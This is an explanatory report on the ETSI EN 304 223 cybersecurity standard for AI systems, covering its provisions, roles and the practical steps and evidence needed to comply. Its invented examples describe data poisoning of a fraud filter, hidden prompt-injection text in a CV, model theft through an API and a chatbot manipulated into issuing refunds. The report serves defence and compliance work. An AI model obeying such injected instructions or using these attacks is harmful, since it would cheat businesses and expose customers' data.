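# Cybersecurity standards for AI systems: implementation steps and evidence of compliance

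## What does a security standard for AI systems ask for?

Security standards for AI systems set out what organisations must do to protect those systems from attack. An AI system here means a working product or service built around one or more AI models, such as a bank's fraud filter or a chatbot that books hospital appointments, together with its data, software, interfaces and settings. The main standard is EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). ETSI, one of three organisations that the European Union recognises as makers of European standards, adopted it on 8 December 2025. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), no earlier global standard had set minimum security requirements for the whole life of an AI system.

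The document is 16 pages long, and six of those pages contain the requirements, which are organised as 13 principles with 72 numbered provisions under them. Each provision is a single requirement or recommendation, usually a sentence or two long. Provision 5.2.2-4, for example, requires the makers and operators of an AI system to publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. None of the provisions contains a figure, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks or a deadline for a patch. Much of the work of applying the standard is therefore deciding what a general sentence means for a particular product, and then collecting evidence that would convince someone else that the product complies.

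### Attacks that ordinary software does not face

Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows. A security flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code, and a patch replaces those lines. Developers instead train a machine-learning model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit a body of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so there are no equivalent lines to replace. Attackers can therefore also target the training examples, the weights, and the finished model's inputs.

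*Guidelines for secure AI system development*, produced jointly by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 16 other countries, groups the possible damage by its effect. An attacker may make the model's predictions worse, get it to let users do things they have no permission to do, or extract sensitive information about the model. AI systems also face the usual threats, such as an attacker using a stolen password to get into a company's database. AI components can also introduce ordinary security flaws. NCSC advises developers to treat a model file from outside as untrusted code, because loading one could let an attacker run programs on the machine.

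Four types of attack matter most for what follows. The examples are invented.

Data poisoning means tampering with training or reference data to change how a system behaves. For example, a bank might retrain its fraud filter every month on payments that customers have marked as genuine or fraudulent. A gang opens a few hundred accounts, sends payments between them in an unusual pattern and marks every one as genuine. After some months the filter lets that pattern through, although nobody has changed its code, and the gang starts using the pattern with stolen cards. ETSI concedes in the standard that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

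Prompt injection is an attack on systems that use large language models. These models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so an attacker can add further instructions, either by typing them into the chat window or by planting them in a document that the system will read later. The second method is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV, in white type on a white page, saying that the candidate deserves the top rating. The recruiter cannot see the line, but the company's screening assistant processes it with the rest of the CV and may move the applicant to the top of the list.

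An attacker can steal a model by breaking in and taking the file with its weights, or by using its answers to train a copy. For example, a rival of a property-valuation company could send descriptions of 200,000 houses to the company's application programming interface (API), the channel through which other programs submit requests, and record the price returned for each. The rival could then train a model on those pairs and get a fair imitation of the original for little more than the cost of the queries.

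The remaining attacks recover information about the training data. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to infer sensitive facts about that data. In membership inference, the attacker tries to learn only whether a particular record was in the training set. Models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. So someone who knows a colleague's medical details could submit them to a clinic's model for predicting relapse among its alcohol patients, and conclude from an unusually confident answer that the colleague had been a patient there.

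### Laws, standards, codes and guidance

Governments and standards bodies have responded to these attacks with both laws and standards. A law such as the EU's AI Act binds everyone within its scope, whereas a standard is not binding on its own. ETSI's *Understanding standards* cites the World Trade Organisation's definition, under which a recognised body approves a standard for repeated use and compliance with it "is not mandatory". Organisations follow standards because customers ask for them, contracts refer to them, or lawmakers have written them into law. For example, IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* describes Australian rules, effective from 4 March 2026, that oblige suppliers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet requirements drawn from ETSI EN 303 645, an older standard on smart devices.

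A voluntary code, such as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), states what a government would like organisations to do without compelling them. Guidance is advice on how to do something, and nobody can conform to it or fail it. Under ETSI's drafting advice, its technical reports may not use "shall" or any other wording that implies a requirement, so TR 104 128, the implementation guide to the standard, can offer only explanation and examples.

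ETSI (2026) defines "shall" and "should" in its Drafting Rules, and EN 304 223 adopts the definitions. "Shall" marks a requirement that a user has to follow strictly to conform to the standard. "Should" marks a course of action that is preferred or considered particularly suitable but is not required. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. ETSI does not allow "must" in its standards except in a direct citation.

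The UK government's code defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". An organisation may ignore the code altogether, but it cannot skip a "shall" and still claim to follow the code. EN 304 223 works the same way unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### From the 2023 guidelines to EN 304 223

The wording of EN 304 223 took about two years to settle, and most of it comes from Britain. It began with guidelines that NCSC and CISA published in November 2023, with contributions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The guidelines contain 17 recommendations in four phases: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. Each recommendation describes a well-run organisation in the second person ("You know where your assets reside"). NCSC did not rank them, and readers cannot tell which parts are indispensable.

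The UK government then turned the advice into a code. It consulted from 15 May to 9 August 2024 and reported that 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, with support for individual principles ranging from 83% to 90%. After the consultation, it added a principle on the end of a system's life and two more groups, Data Custodians and affected entities. The final code was published on 31 January 2025 with 13 principles, and every provision uses "shall" or "should".

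The code repeats several headings from the guidelines almost unchanged, including "Secure your supply chain" and "Document your data, models and prompts". NCSC had also urged providers to make the most secure setting the default and to give customers good audit logs at no extra charge, but neither the code nor the ETSI texts that followed include equivalent advice. This may be partly because the UK government wanted readers to treat the code as an addendum to its separate code of practice for software.

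The government had intended from the start for ETSI to build on the code. In April 2025 ETSI issued *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a technical specification, TS 104 223. A technical specification is quicker to issue because it needs only the approval of the committee that drafted it. A European Standard, or EN, goes to a vote of the national standards organisations. According to ETSI's *Standards making process*, each organisation consults nationally and then casts a weighted vote, and a draft needs at least 71% of the weighted votes to pass. EN 304 223 went through this procedure from 8 September to 8 December 2025. National bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish the text as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting standard. In Estonia, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has been valid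 since 31 December 2025, and EVS, the national standards body, lists no related directive or regulation.

The procedure was the one ETSI uses for standards its own members propose. Harmonised standards, by contrast, start with a request from the European Commission. Once the Commission has cited one in the EU's Official Journal, those who follow it have a legal presumption of compliance.

The provisions read the same in the specification and the standard, and both repeat the UK code apart from small edits. In one edit, ETSI added cross-references to two provisions about data and appears to have swapped them, so the reference for advice on securing data leads to the clause on supply chains, and the reference for the provisions on open source leads to the clause on infrastructure.

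A more consequential change is that 21 outside texts, which the specification listed as necessary for applying it, are only optional reading in the European Standard. They include ISO/IEC 27001 (the international standard for managing information security) and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Under the Drafting Rules, ETSI treats the requirements in a necessary reference as part of the document that cites it. Because the 21 texts are now optional, an organisation that wants to conform has to satisfy only the provisions of EN 304 223, which makes the assessor's job much easier.

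On its web page *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the UK government promises to update its code to mirror the ETSI standard. The trade association techUK expected the update soon in January 2026 (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026), but the government's page still listed none in May 2026. The two texts differ so little that a company following one is in practice following the other.

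### Who has to do what

EN 304 223 applies to AI models and systems, including deep neural networks and generative AI. ETSI did not design it for academics who create and test systems purely for research and will never deploy them. A university would presumably come within scope once it opened its experimental chatbot to applicants. Small companies get no exemption. ETSI notes that some provisions for Developers are less applicable where open-source models are involved, but it refers readers to its implementation guide instead of listing them.

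The standard divides the work among roles. A Developer is any business, organisation or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A System Operator deploys a system within its own infrastructure or maintains it, or does so for others under contract. A Data Custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data that a system uses. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. ETSI also defines "Affected entities", confusingly, as people and technologies that the AI system does *not* directly affect.

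For the hospital chatbot, the software company that adapts the language model is the Developer, and the hospital is the System Operator. The department that decides which patient records the chatbot may consult is a Data Custodian. Other organisations that control the data used to train the original model may also be Data Custodians. Patients who type in questions are End-users. If the hospital's own engineers trained the model further on hospital documents, the hospital would also become a Developer and take on the provisions for both roles. The definition does not make clear whether a company adapts another firm's model if it only writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's question.

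Most of the duties fall on Developers and System Operators. Data Custodians have duties of their own in only five provisions, and End-users in just one, which requires them to protect sensitive data against unauthorised access. Nearly every principle opens with a line naming the roles it primarily applies to, but these lines are only a rough guide. Principle 7, on the supply chain, lists Data Custodians although none of its six provisions mentions them, and Principle 10 has no such line.

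### The 13 principles

ETSI arranges the principles in five phases, from design to end of life. In the table, D stands for Developers, SO for System Operators and DC for Data Custodians. The last two columns divide the provisions by their strongest verb, so a provision with both "shall" and "should" counts as a "shall".

| Phase | Principle | Primarily for | "Shall" | Only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
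| Design | 1. Awareness of AI threats and risks | D, SO, DC | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as function | D, SO | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluating threats and managing risks | D, SO | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Human responsibility | D, SO | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identifying and protecting assets | D, SO, DC | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure infrastructure | D, SO | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure supply chain | D, SO, DC | 6 | 0 |
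| Development | 8. Documenting data, models and prompts | D | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Testing and evaluation | D, SO | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communication with End-users and Affected Entities | none given | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Updates, patches and mitigations | D, SO | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring behaviour | D, SO | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Disposal of data and models | D, SO | 2 | 0 |
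| **Total** | | | **49** | **23** |

Provision numbers follow the document's clauses. For example, provision 5.2.4-1.2 is the second sub-provision of the first provision in clause 5.2.4, which contains Principle 8. Sub-provisions count separately here because their verbs often differ from those of the provision above them. Four provisions (5.1.2-7, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-2 and 5.2.4-1) mix the two verbs, and counting those four as recommendations would give totals of 45 and 27.

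### "Shall" and "should" in practice

Recommendations outnumber requirements in three principles: human responsibility, testing, and monitoring. These are the activities that would reveal failures in an organisation's other measures. Maintenance is the only phase with more recommendations than requirements, by five to three.

For example, ETSI's provision 5.4.2-1 requires System Operators to log system and user actions, but 5.4.2-2 only recommends that they analyse the logs to detect anomalies, breaches and unexpected behaviour. An operator can therefore claim conformity without ever analysing its logs. The logs could still help with investigating an incident, which ETSI also intends them for, but someone would first have to notice the incident by other means.

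Other provisions also combine requirements with recommendations. Developers must test the models and systems they release, and the standard recommends that they use independent testers and pass the findings on to System Operators. Developers must also document where their public training data came from and how they obtained it. The standard only recommends recording the web address and time of collection, even though ETSI explains that these details let a developer check whether a reported poisoning attack reached its data.

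An assessor could argue that some requirements already contain a recommendation. Provision 5.2.4-3 only recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts, but 5.1.2-3 requires Developers to create an audit trail that includes the "lifecycle management" of prompts, which seems to cover changes to them. Developers and System Operators also have to create, test and maintain a recovery plan. The ability to restore a known good state is only a recommendation, though a recovery plan would normally need it. An organisation that skips the 23 recommendations may therefore have difficulty meeting the 49 requirements.

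The provisions on the four types of attack also vary in strength, and those on data poisoning are the firmest. Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians have to check and sanitise data, in addition to the duty to document public sources. To prevent model theft, Developers who offer an API have to apply controls such as limits on the rate of queries, and give confidential weights and training data "proportionate" protection. Developers *should* evaluate whether a model's outputs would allow somebody to reverse-engineer the model or its training data.

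Prompt injection appears only once in the document, in the introduction. Under provision 5.1.3-1, threat modelling (the structured analysis of who could attack a system, how, and with what effect) *should* address data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, but the provision does not list prompt injection. A chatbot operator therefore has to rely on more general provisions. Provision 5.1.2-6 limits an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs to function. Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to make sure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, which ETSI defines as attempts to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. Prompt injection fits that definition, so a threat model that left it out might satisfy the wording of 5.1.3-1, but its owner would struggle to show that the system meets 5.1.2-2.

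The total of 49 is a poor measure of the work involved. Eleven of the requirements begin with "if" or "where" and apply only when a condition holds, such as a Developer offering an API. Others leave room for judgement through words such as "appropriate" and "where possible". Provision 5.1.2-2 has no qualifier, but no one could meet it if "withstand" meant defeating every attack. When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, it quoted Scott Cadzow, who chairs the responsible committee, as promising organisations "full confidence" in their AI systems. But according to Provision 5.1.3-4, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply. The standard leaves the organisation to decide how much resistance is enough for a given system.

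## How does a general requirement become a task that can be finished?

An organisation can turn a provision into a finished task by making and recording seven decisions: whether the provision applies, who is responsible, what threat is at issue, which control to use, what result will be good enough, what evidence to keep and when to review the matter. A control is a technical or organisational measure that carries out a provision. The organisation sets the acceptance criterion, which is the result that will be good enough, before anyone runs a test, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the outcome.

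ETSI does not lay down this sequence in EN 304 223, but other bodies recommend a similar one. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, advises providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to list the system's assets and the people who deal with them, work out how the two relate, look for vulnerabilities, put controls in place, and periodically review whether the controls are effective. The five steps do not include deciding in advance what "effective" means, which can matter a great deal, as the following invented example shows.

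### Seven decisions about one provision

The property-valuation company from the previous section sells its estimates through an API, and a rival could copy its model by sending in descriptions of 200,000 houses. Under provision 5.2.2-2, a Developer that offers an API to external customers has to apply controls that mitigate attacks made through it.

The provision applies because estate agents outside the company pay to use the API. If only the company's own staff used the model, the company could record the provision as not applicable and give that reason. The provision is addressed to Developers, so the company is responsible and assigns the work to the engineer who runs the API. The threat is that a rival could copy the model by collecting its valuations. As a control, the engineer limits each account to 100 valuations a day, which is more than most estate agents need. At that rate, a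 rival with one account would take five and a half years to collect 200,000 valuations.

An acceptance criterion works better if it starts from the threat. If the criterion were only that the API refuses an account's 101st request of the day, the limit would pass, but the rival could open 20 accounts and finish in 100 days. The company could instead train imitations of its own model on samples of different sizes to find out how many valuations a rival would need for a copy good enough to sell. If the answer were about 40,000, the criterion could be that no customer can collect that many in a year, with all accounts that share a company name or a payment card counted as one customer. The engineer would then have to apply the daily limit to customers instead of accounts, which would hold each customer to 36,500 a year.

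As evidence, the company keeps the API's settings, the results of the experiment on which the figure of 40,000 is based, and the record of a test in which staff tried to get around the limit by using several accounts. A rival with invented company names and several payment cards would still get around it, and the company records this as a remaining risk. It also sets a date for the next review and lists events that would prompt an earlier one, such as a new price plan for bulk customers.

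### The implementation guide and its four scenarios

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) goes through the provisions one by one in 74 pages, so organisations do not have to work out every threat and control for themselves. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned the company Kainos to write an implementation guide because many people who answered its consultation had asked for more detail, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). DSIT then took the guide to ETSI along with the code.

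Each entry in the guide gives the text of the provision, a description of the threat behind it, example measures with notes on how they would work in four scenarios, and further reading. The scenarios are a chatbot built on a bought-in model, a fraud detector, a provider of a large model, and a small organisation that releases a model openly. For the chatbot, ETSI's examples are a large enterprise, a hospital, a local council, and a small shop whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders.

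The measures vary because the four organisations control different parts of their systems. Provision 5.1.3-1.2, for example, requires Developers to manage the risks of model functions that the system does not need, such as image recognition in a model that a company uses only for text. The table gives the measures that ETSI suggests.

| Scenario | What the organisation does | Measure for unneeded functions |
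|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on a bought-in model | Builds a text chatbot on a model that it reaches through another company's API | Blocks speech functions at the API or with guardrails (rules that limit what a system accepts or produces) |
| Fraud detector | Takes an openly available classification model, trains it further and hosts it | Removes or disables features such as image processing and location-based prediction |
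| Provider of a large model | Builds a model for text, audio and images and sells access to it | Offers a separate API for text only, and specific voices instead of voice cloning |
| Openly released model | Develops a model for legal and contract work and publishes it | Adds safety measures against general use and explains the reasons to users |

The chatbot company cannot change the model, so it controls the model's inputs. The provider can redesign the product it sells. The measure for the openly released model is the weakest of the four, because people who download a model can retrain it and undo its restrictions.

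ETSI accepts other solutions and variants of these examples. It also says that organisations follow recommendations unless they are not appropriate, for instance because of the type of model. This is stricter than the definition of "should" in the Drafting Rules, so organisations have good reason to record why they left out a recommendation.

The guide is less useful for setting acceptance criteria and review dates. ETSI says that "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk, so each organisation has to choose its own interval. The guide also doesn't explain how to verify conformity with each provision. For that, ETSI refers readers of the standard to TS 104 216, which was still in development in January 2026 according to wired-gov, a British public-sector news service. The chatbot company in the table therefore has to devise its own check. For example,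 it could send 50 image and audio files to the text chatbot and require that none reaches the model.

### Threat modelling

Under provision 5.1.3-1, Developers and System Operators must analyse the threats to their systems and manage the risks. ETSI advises them to document each threat, its likelihood, and the severity of its effects on the model and the wider system. They then list countermeasures from public catalogues, such as MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI, or the AI Exchange from OWASP, a software security non-profit.

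For the CV-screening assistant from the previous section, the work could begin with a diagram of how data moves. The applicant uploads a CV, a program extracts the text, the model rates it, and the rating goes to the recruiter. The applicant controls everything that enters at the first step, including any hidden text. The team could also ask what happens if the applicant uploads a photograph or a recording instead. ETSI recommends modelling such attacks even if the system has no use for images, as long as the underlying model can process them.

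The system diagram for a fraud detector needs to cover more, because the company also trains the model. ETSI recommends including both the development environment, where an attacker could poison the training data or tamper with the model, and the running system, where criminals could shape their payments to escape detection.

The next step is to rank the threats. In the guide, ETSI suggests scoring them by impact and likelihood, in line with the organisation's risk tolerance. It rates indirect prompt injection as high for a chatbot that helps with recruitment and low for one that summarises internal documents. Applicants are strangers who could gain from manipulating the chatbot, while internal documents usually come from colleagues. The low rating would no longer be justified if someone saved a supplier's proposal among the internal documents.

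ETSI defines threat modelling as part of design and development, but Provision 5.1.3-1.1 also requires it whenever a new or changed setting creates security risks, at any stage of the system's life. The guide's examples include letting users send feedback to a chatbot, which gives attackers another input field, and changing the threshold at which a fraud detector raises an alarm.

Provision 5.1.3-2 deals with threats that Developers cannot resolve. Developers have to tell System Operators about them, so that the operators can include them in their own threat models, and System Operators have to tell End-users. ETSI gives the example of an application that summarises documents and may be open to indirect prompt injection. An operator that knows this can check PDF files before the model reads them. The provider of a large model can publish the known risks in its API documentation. The fraud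 detector's operator can watch incoming payments for suspicious patterns.

The maker of the CV assistant might tell employers that hidden text can raise a candidate's rating and that it has found no reliable way to prevent this. An employer could then compare the extracted text with what is visible on the page, and tell its recruiters to read the top-rated CVs themselves. The maker must pass on the warning, but it only "should" describe the risk, its possible effects and the recommended action. A single line in the terms of use saying that the product may be vulnerable to prompt injection would therefore arguably satisfy the requirement without helping anyone manage the risk.

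Responsibility for a risk may also lie with another company, such as the model's supplier. In that case, ETSI recommends that System Operators get assurance that that company can deal with it. ETSI also recommends continuous monitoring and review of the infrastructure. DSIT had announced after the consultation that it was changing this provision to "shall", but the European Standard uses "should".

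### Permissions for a shop's chatbot

In an invented example, the owner of an online garden furniture shop wants a chatbot that tells customers where their orders are. The two people in customer service will continue to handle refunds. The shop's web developer builds the chatbot on a model accessed through another company's API and runs it on the shop's website, which makes the shop both Developer and System Operator. Provision 5.1.2-6 applies because the chatbot has to read data from the order system. The shop has to limit the chatbot's permissions to what it needs and assess the risks of those permissions.

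Other programs can use the order system to look up orders, change addresses, cancel orders and issue refunds. The quickest way to connect the chatbot would be to give it the same account as the customer service staff and write in the system prompt that it must never issue a refund. The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time. However, a customer could write a message that persuades it to issue one, or hide instructions in an order's delivery note, which the chatbot reads when it looks up the order. The order system would then issue the refund, because the chatbot's account has permission to request it.

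ETSI warns in its guide that attackers can coerce AI systems into taking actions. It says the risk assessment should cover every possible state of the model, including ones the designers did not expect. It suggests listing all the proposed connections with their permissions and asking a security specialist what harm they could do with them. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and partners from 18 other countries, likewise advises organisations to track an AI system's connections and check that the use case requires each one.

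The specialist could refund every order in the database with the staff account. An account that can only read orders would prevent them from moving any money, but they could still collect every customer's name and address. The shop therefore needs to restrict which orders the chatbot can read as well as what it can do with them. The row below records the seven decisions.

| Does it apply? | Responsible | Threat | Control | Acceptance criterion | Evidence | Next review |
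|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes. The chatbot reads data from the order system. | The shop, as Developer and System Operator. The web developer does the work and the owner signs the risk assessment. | A customer's message, or text hidden in a delivery note, makes the chatbot issue a refund or reveal someone else's order. | The chatbot has its own account, which can only read the status, items and delivery date of orders. The website's login, not the model, identifies the customer, and the order system returns only that customer's orders. | Using the chatbot's account directly, a tester gets a refusal from every function that changes an order or issues a refund, and no data from 50 attempts to read other customers' orders. | Export of the account's permissions; test script with dated results; signed risk assessment with the list of connections. | Before any new function or connection, after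 each update of the order system, and at least every six months. |

The tester uses the account directly, without going through the model. A model's answers vary, so 100 refusals would not prove that the 101st attempt will fail. The order system applies the same rule to every request, so the shop can reasonably require that no forbidden request succeeds.

The row does not cover every problem with refunds. A manipulated chatbot could still falsely tell a customer that the money is on its way. This requires no permission, so the shop has to deal with it under provision 5.1.2-2, on withstanding attacks.

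The owner may later decide that the chatbot should issue small refunds itself, for example up to £20. Its functions would then require permission to issue refunds, so the shop could grant it without breaching the first half of 5.1.2-6. An owner can justify almost any permission by widening the system's purpose. The risk assessment is the main safeguard against this, because it has to cover the new permission. ANSSI recommends matching a system's autonomy to the risk analysis and to how critical its actions are, with human approval where necessary. The shop could set the £20 limit in the order system and hold each refund until an employee confirms it.

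### Could two assessors disagree?

Two assessors would probably reach the same verdict on the shop's test results, but other provisions leave more room for argument. Under 5.2.1-4.2, Developers have to put "proportionate" protections in place for training data and model weights that could be confidential, and assessors could defend different readings of that wording. One might be satisfied that the valuation company encrypts its weights and lets only four employees open them. Another might expect the company to keep the weights on machines with no internet connection because they are its main asset.

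Under Provision 5.1.3-1.3, System Operators must apply controls to the risks they have identified, but they can weigh considerations including cost and their corporate risk tolerance. Two hospitals with the same chatbot could therefore choose different controls and both conform. A careless operator might defend a weak control by saying that it tolerates a lot of risk.

That defence would be weak, because the provision does not override the others. The shop, for example, could not justify keeping the staff account by arguing that a separate one would take a day's work, since 5.1.2-6 makes no exception for cost.

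Many respondents to the UK government's consultation on its draft code also worried about vague wording. DSIT asked whether the code was detailed enough to improve the security of AI, and of 107 respondents 45% said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. Even among those who said yes and gave reasons, the most common comment was a request for more detail. The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers, said in its response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI*, that the term "assets" was too vague because anything can be an asset. It also asked for clear examples of a good outcome. ETSI still does not define "assets" in the European Standard, although provision 5.2.1-1 requires a comprehensive inventory of them.

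DSIT decided against adding sub-provisions because it did not want the code to be prescriptive. For the same reason, it removed fixed time periods from the principle on staff awareness, where IET had wanted a review at least every six months. It also cut back the provisions on security testing after some respondents called them too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for such tests.

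A fixed list of controls would make assessors more consistent, but it would suit few systems. A rule that every Developer must block speech functions at the API would make sense for a text chatbot but not for a fraud detector. The list would also go out of date quickly as new attacks appeared. ETSI describes a case in which attackers suddenly start using emoticons to get prompt injections past a chatbot's safety measures, and the organisation has to build new guardrails. An organisation that had met every item on last year's list would comply and still be exposed to such an attack. For similar reasons, AESIA warns readers not to treat its guide as a complete list of threats.

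British practice in other areas of security also supports this argument. NCSC's *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0*, which is for providers of essential services, sets out 41 outcomes instead of a checklist. An organisation that picks controls from a catalogue without considering how they contribute to security normally fails the outcome on managing risk.

NCSC gives assessors much more guidance than ETSI does. For each outcome, it describes what success and failure typically look like. An organisation normally fails the outcome on decision-making if its managers know their risk appetite only in vague terms such as "cautious", or if they rate almost every risk as medium. An operator that claimed a high risk tolerance without defining it would fail for the same reason. The framework still relies on expert judgement, but NCSC expects each sector's oversight body to set the level that organisations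 must reach. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not describe success or failure in this way, and nobody sets a level for organisations that follow it voluntarily. The strong case against a fixed list of controls does not explain these omissions.

Organisations can make up for part of this with their own acceptance criteria. An assessor who visits the valuation company can ask whether 40,000 valuations is the right figure and check it against the company's experiment, instead of debating what "mitigate" means in general. But a company could choose a criterion it knows it will pass, so the assessor has to judge the criterion before looking at the result.

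## In what order should the work be done?

The five phases of EN 304 223 follow a system's life and do not rank the work by urgency, so an organisation that used them as a project plan would do some of it too late. Logging, for example, comes under maintenance, the fourth phase, but a company that set up its logs only after release would have no record of what its first users did. Secure deletion comes under the fifth phase, but a company that relies on a supplier's model needs the supplier to promise deletion in the contract they sign before development starts.

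ETSI acknowledges in its implementation guide that some principles also matter outside the phase they are listed under. Its example is testing, which it lists under development but which is also very important for deployment. An organisation can work out a more useful order by asking which tasks depend on the results of others.

### Which tasks depend on others

The decision whether to use AI at all comes first, because it may end the project. Provision 5.1.2-1 requires the organisation to document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks of an AI system and the ways to reduce them. For simple jobs such as summarising text, ETSI suggests considering an algorithm made for that task, since a large language model brings more complexity and risk. If the organisation can't tell whether AI will do the job without trying it, a rough prototype with made-up data and no connections to other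 systems can inform the decision at little risk.

The organisation then names the people responsible and trains them. Developers need training before they start the threat model, because those who have never heard of indirect prompt injection will leave it out. Staff who will use the system need training before they get access.

Under Principle 1, ETSI requires organisations to include AI in their existing security training, keep that content up to date, and tailor it to people's roles. Developers must learn secure coding and system design for AI. All staff, including those who never use or work on the system, must keep up with AI-related threats, but they can do this alongside the project without delaying it. For a chatbot, ETSI suggests teaching engineers to check inputs for prompt injection, risk officers to model threats, and IT operations staff to maintain controls in the running system.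 It advises large organisations to review the material at least once a year.

The next step is an inventory of the models, data, software and connections that make up the system. ETSI puts this in the development phase, after threat modelling, but doing it first makes the team less likely to leave components out of the threat model. For a new system, the first version of the inventory can list the planned parts.

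The threat model shows which permissions to refuse, what to ask of suppliers and what to test. The choice of supplier also affects the threat model, because the supplier's AI model may accept images or have other functions that the team did not expect. The team therefore needs to draft the threat model before choosing a supplier and revise it afterwards.

Supplier checks come before most of the building work because a failed check can mean redoing it. In one of ETSI's examples, the makers of a chatbot switch to another model provider after the first refuses contract terms on encryption, data retention and retraining. Some later duties also depend on the contract. System Operators must tell End-users before updating a model, and ETSI suggests at least a month's notice. An operator can give that notice only if its supplier warns it earlier.

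The organisation has to separate its development and live environments before developers start working with sensitive data. Testing requires a nearly finished system, and user guidance depends on the test results because the operator has to explain the system's limitations and likely failures. Before release, the organisation also needs working logs, a published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, and tested plans for incidents and recovery. Monitoring comes last, since staff can recognise unusual behaviour more easily if the tests have shown them what is normal.

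### Evidence that nobody can recreate

An organisation has to start collecting evidence that it cannot recreate later, such as conversation logs, before it does the other work. Collection should begin no later than when someone writes the first prompt or downloads the first document. The organisation can draw a system diagram or write a policy at any time.

The origin of training data is one example. Suppose an attacker alters an online encyclopedia article for three days in March, and the site reports this in June. A Developer that recorded the address and time of every download can check whether it copied the altered version. The addresses alone are not enough, because by June the page shows the corrected text. ETSI recommends a similar log for public documents that a chatbot looks up while answering, even though they aren't training data.

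A Developer has to calculate the file hashes for its model components when it releases them. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires Developers that make model components available to others to release the hashes, so that recipients can check their copies. If a Developer waits a year to calculate a hash and an intruder has altered the stored file in the meantime, the new hash will match the altered file. The Developer could then recover the original hash only from an untouched copy kept elsewhere.

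Old system prompts also disappear easily, because changing one takes seconds. ETSI suggests recording the date of each change, who made it and what it was. Version control software, which keeps every earlier version of a file, does most of this automatically. Without this history, a hospital that receives a complaint in May about advice its chatbot gave in March would not know which instructions the chatbot was following. It would also need to know which version of the supplier's model was running and which documents the chatbot had looked up.

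A team can use the same software to show that it wrote its acceptance criteria before running a test. An undated document is not enough, because nobody can convincingly date it afterwards.

### The order in official guidance

*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), comes fairly close to an official order of work. These guidelines for public bodies are advisory and broadly follow EN 304 223. They consist mostly of questions, some of which imply a sequence. NCSC-IE asks whether management formally approves a project before development, and whether the organisation sets its security requirements before it selects a vendor. It also asks for readiness criteria before testing, sign-off before deployment, and training before staff get access to AI tools.

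NCSC-IE covers the asset record before threat modelling, as the dependencies suggest. The Spanish agency AESIA also starts with a list of assets. However, NCSC-IE covers the choice of supplier in the design stage and threat modelling only in development, so the organisation chooses its supplier using a general risk assessment. This is workable for a standard product, but a draft threat model gives the buyer more specific questions to ask.

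*Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (Polemi and Praça, 2023), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, recommends that an organisation first secure the ordinary IT that hosts its AI, then add measures specific to AI, and finally add those for its own sector, such as health. This order applies to the whole organisation, so it does not conflict with a sequence for a single project. For example, a hospital whose receptionists all share one password for the booking system should fix that before it turns to the chatbot's permissions.

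### A hospital's chatbot

In one of ETSI's scenarios, a hospital develops a chatbot for appointments and general health advice. In the invented version here, the hospital's own IT department builds the chatbot on a model accessed through a supplier's API, so the hospital is both Developer and System Operator. Patients can use the chatbot to book, move and cancel appointments. For health questions, it looks up passages in the hospital's leaflets and on public health websites.

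The stages below follow the dependencies. The weeks are illustrative, and a real project could take much more or less time.

| Stage | Owner | Main provisions | Check before the next stage | Record left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Start the records (day 1) | Lead developer | 5.1.2-3, 5.2.4-3 | A trial change to a prompt appears in the history with name and date | Version history; log of documents with source and time |
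| 1. Decide whether to use AI (weeks 1–3) | Head of outpatient services | 5.1.2-1, 5.1.2-1.1 | Management accepts the reasons why a web form and the telephone are not enough | Signed assessment; list of data the chatbot may use |
| 2. Name and train people (weeks 4–5) | Head of IT security | 5.1.1-1, 5.1.1-1.1, 5.1.1-2.2 | Every role has a name beside it, and the developers have finished their training | List of roles; dated training material and attendance |
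| 3. Inventory and threat model (weeks 6–8) | Lead developer | 5.2.1-1, 5.1.3-1, 5.1.3-1.2 | The threat model covers every connection in the inventory, and each threat has a planned control or a signed acceptance | Inventory; threat model; test criteria |
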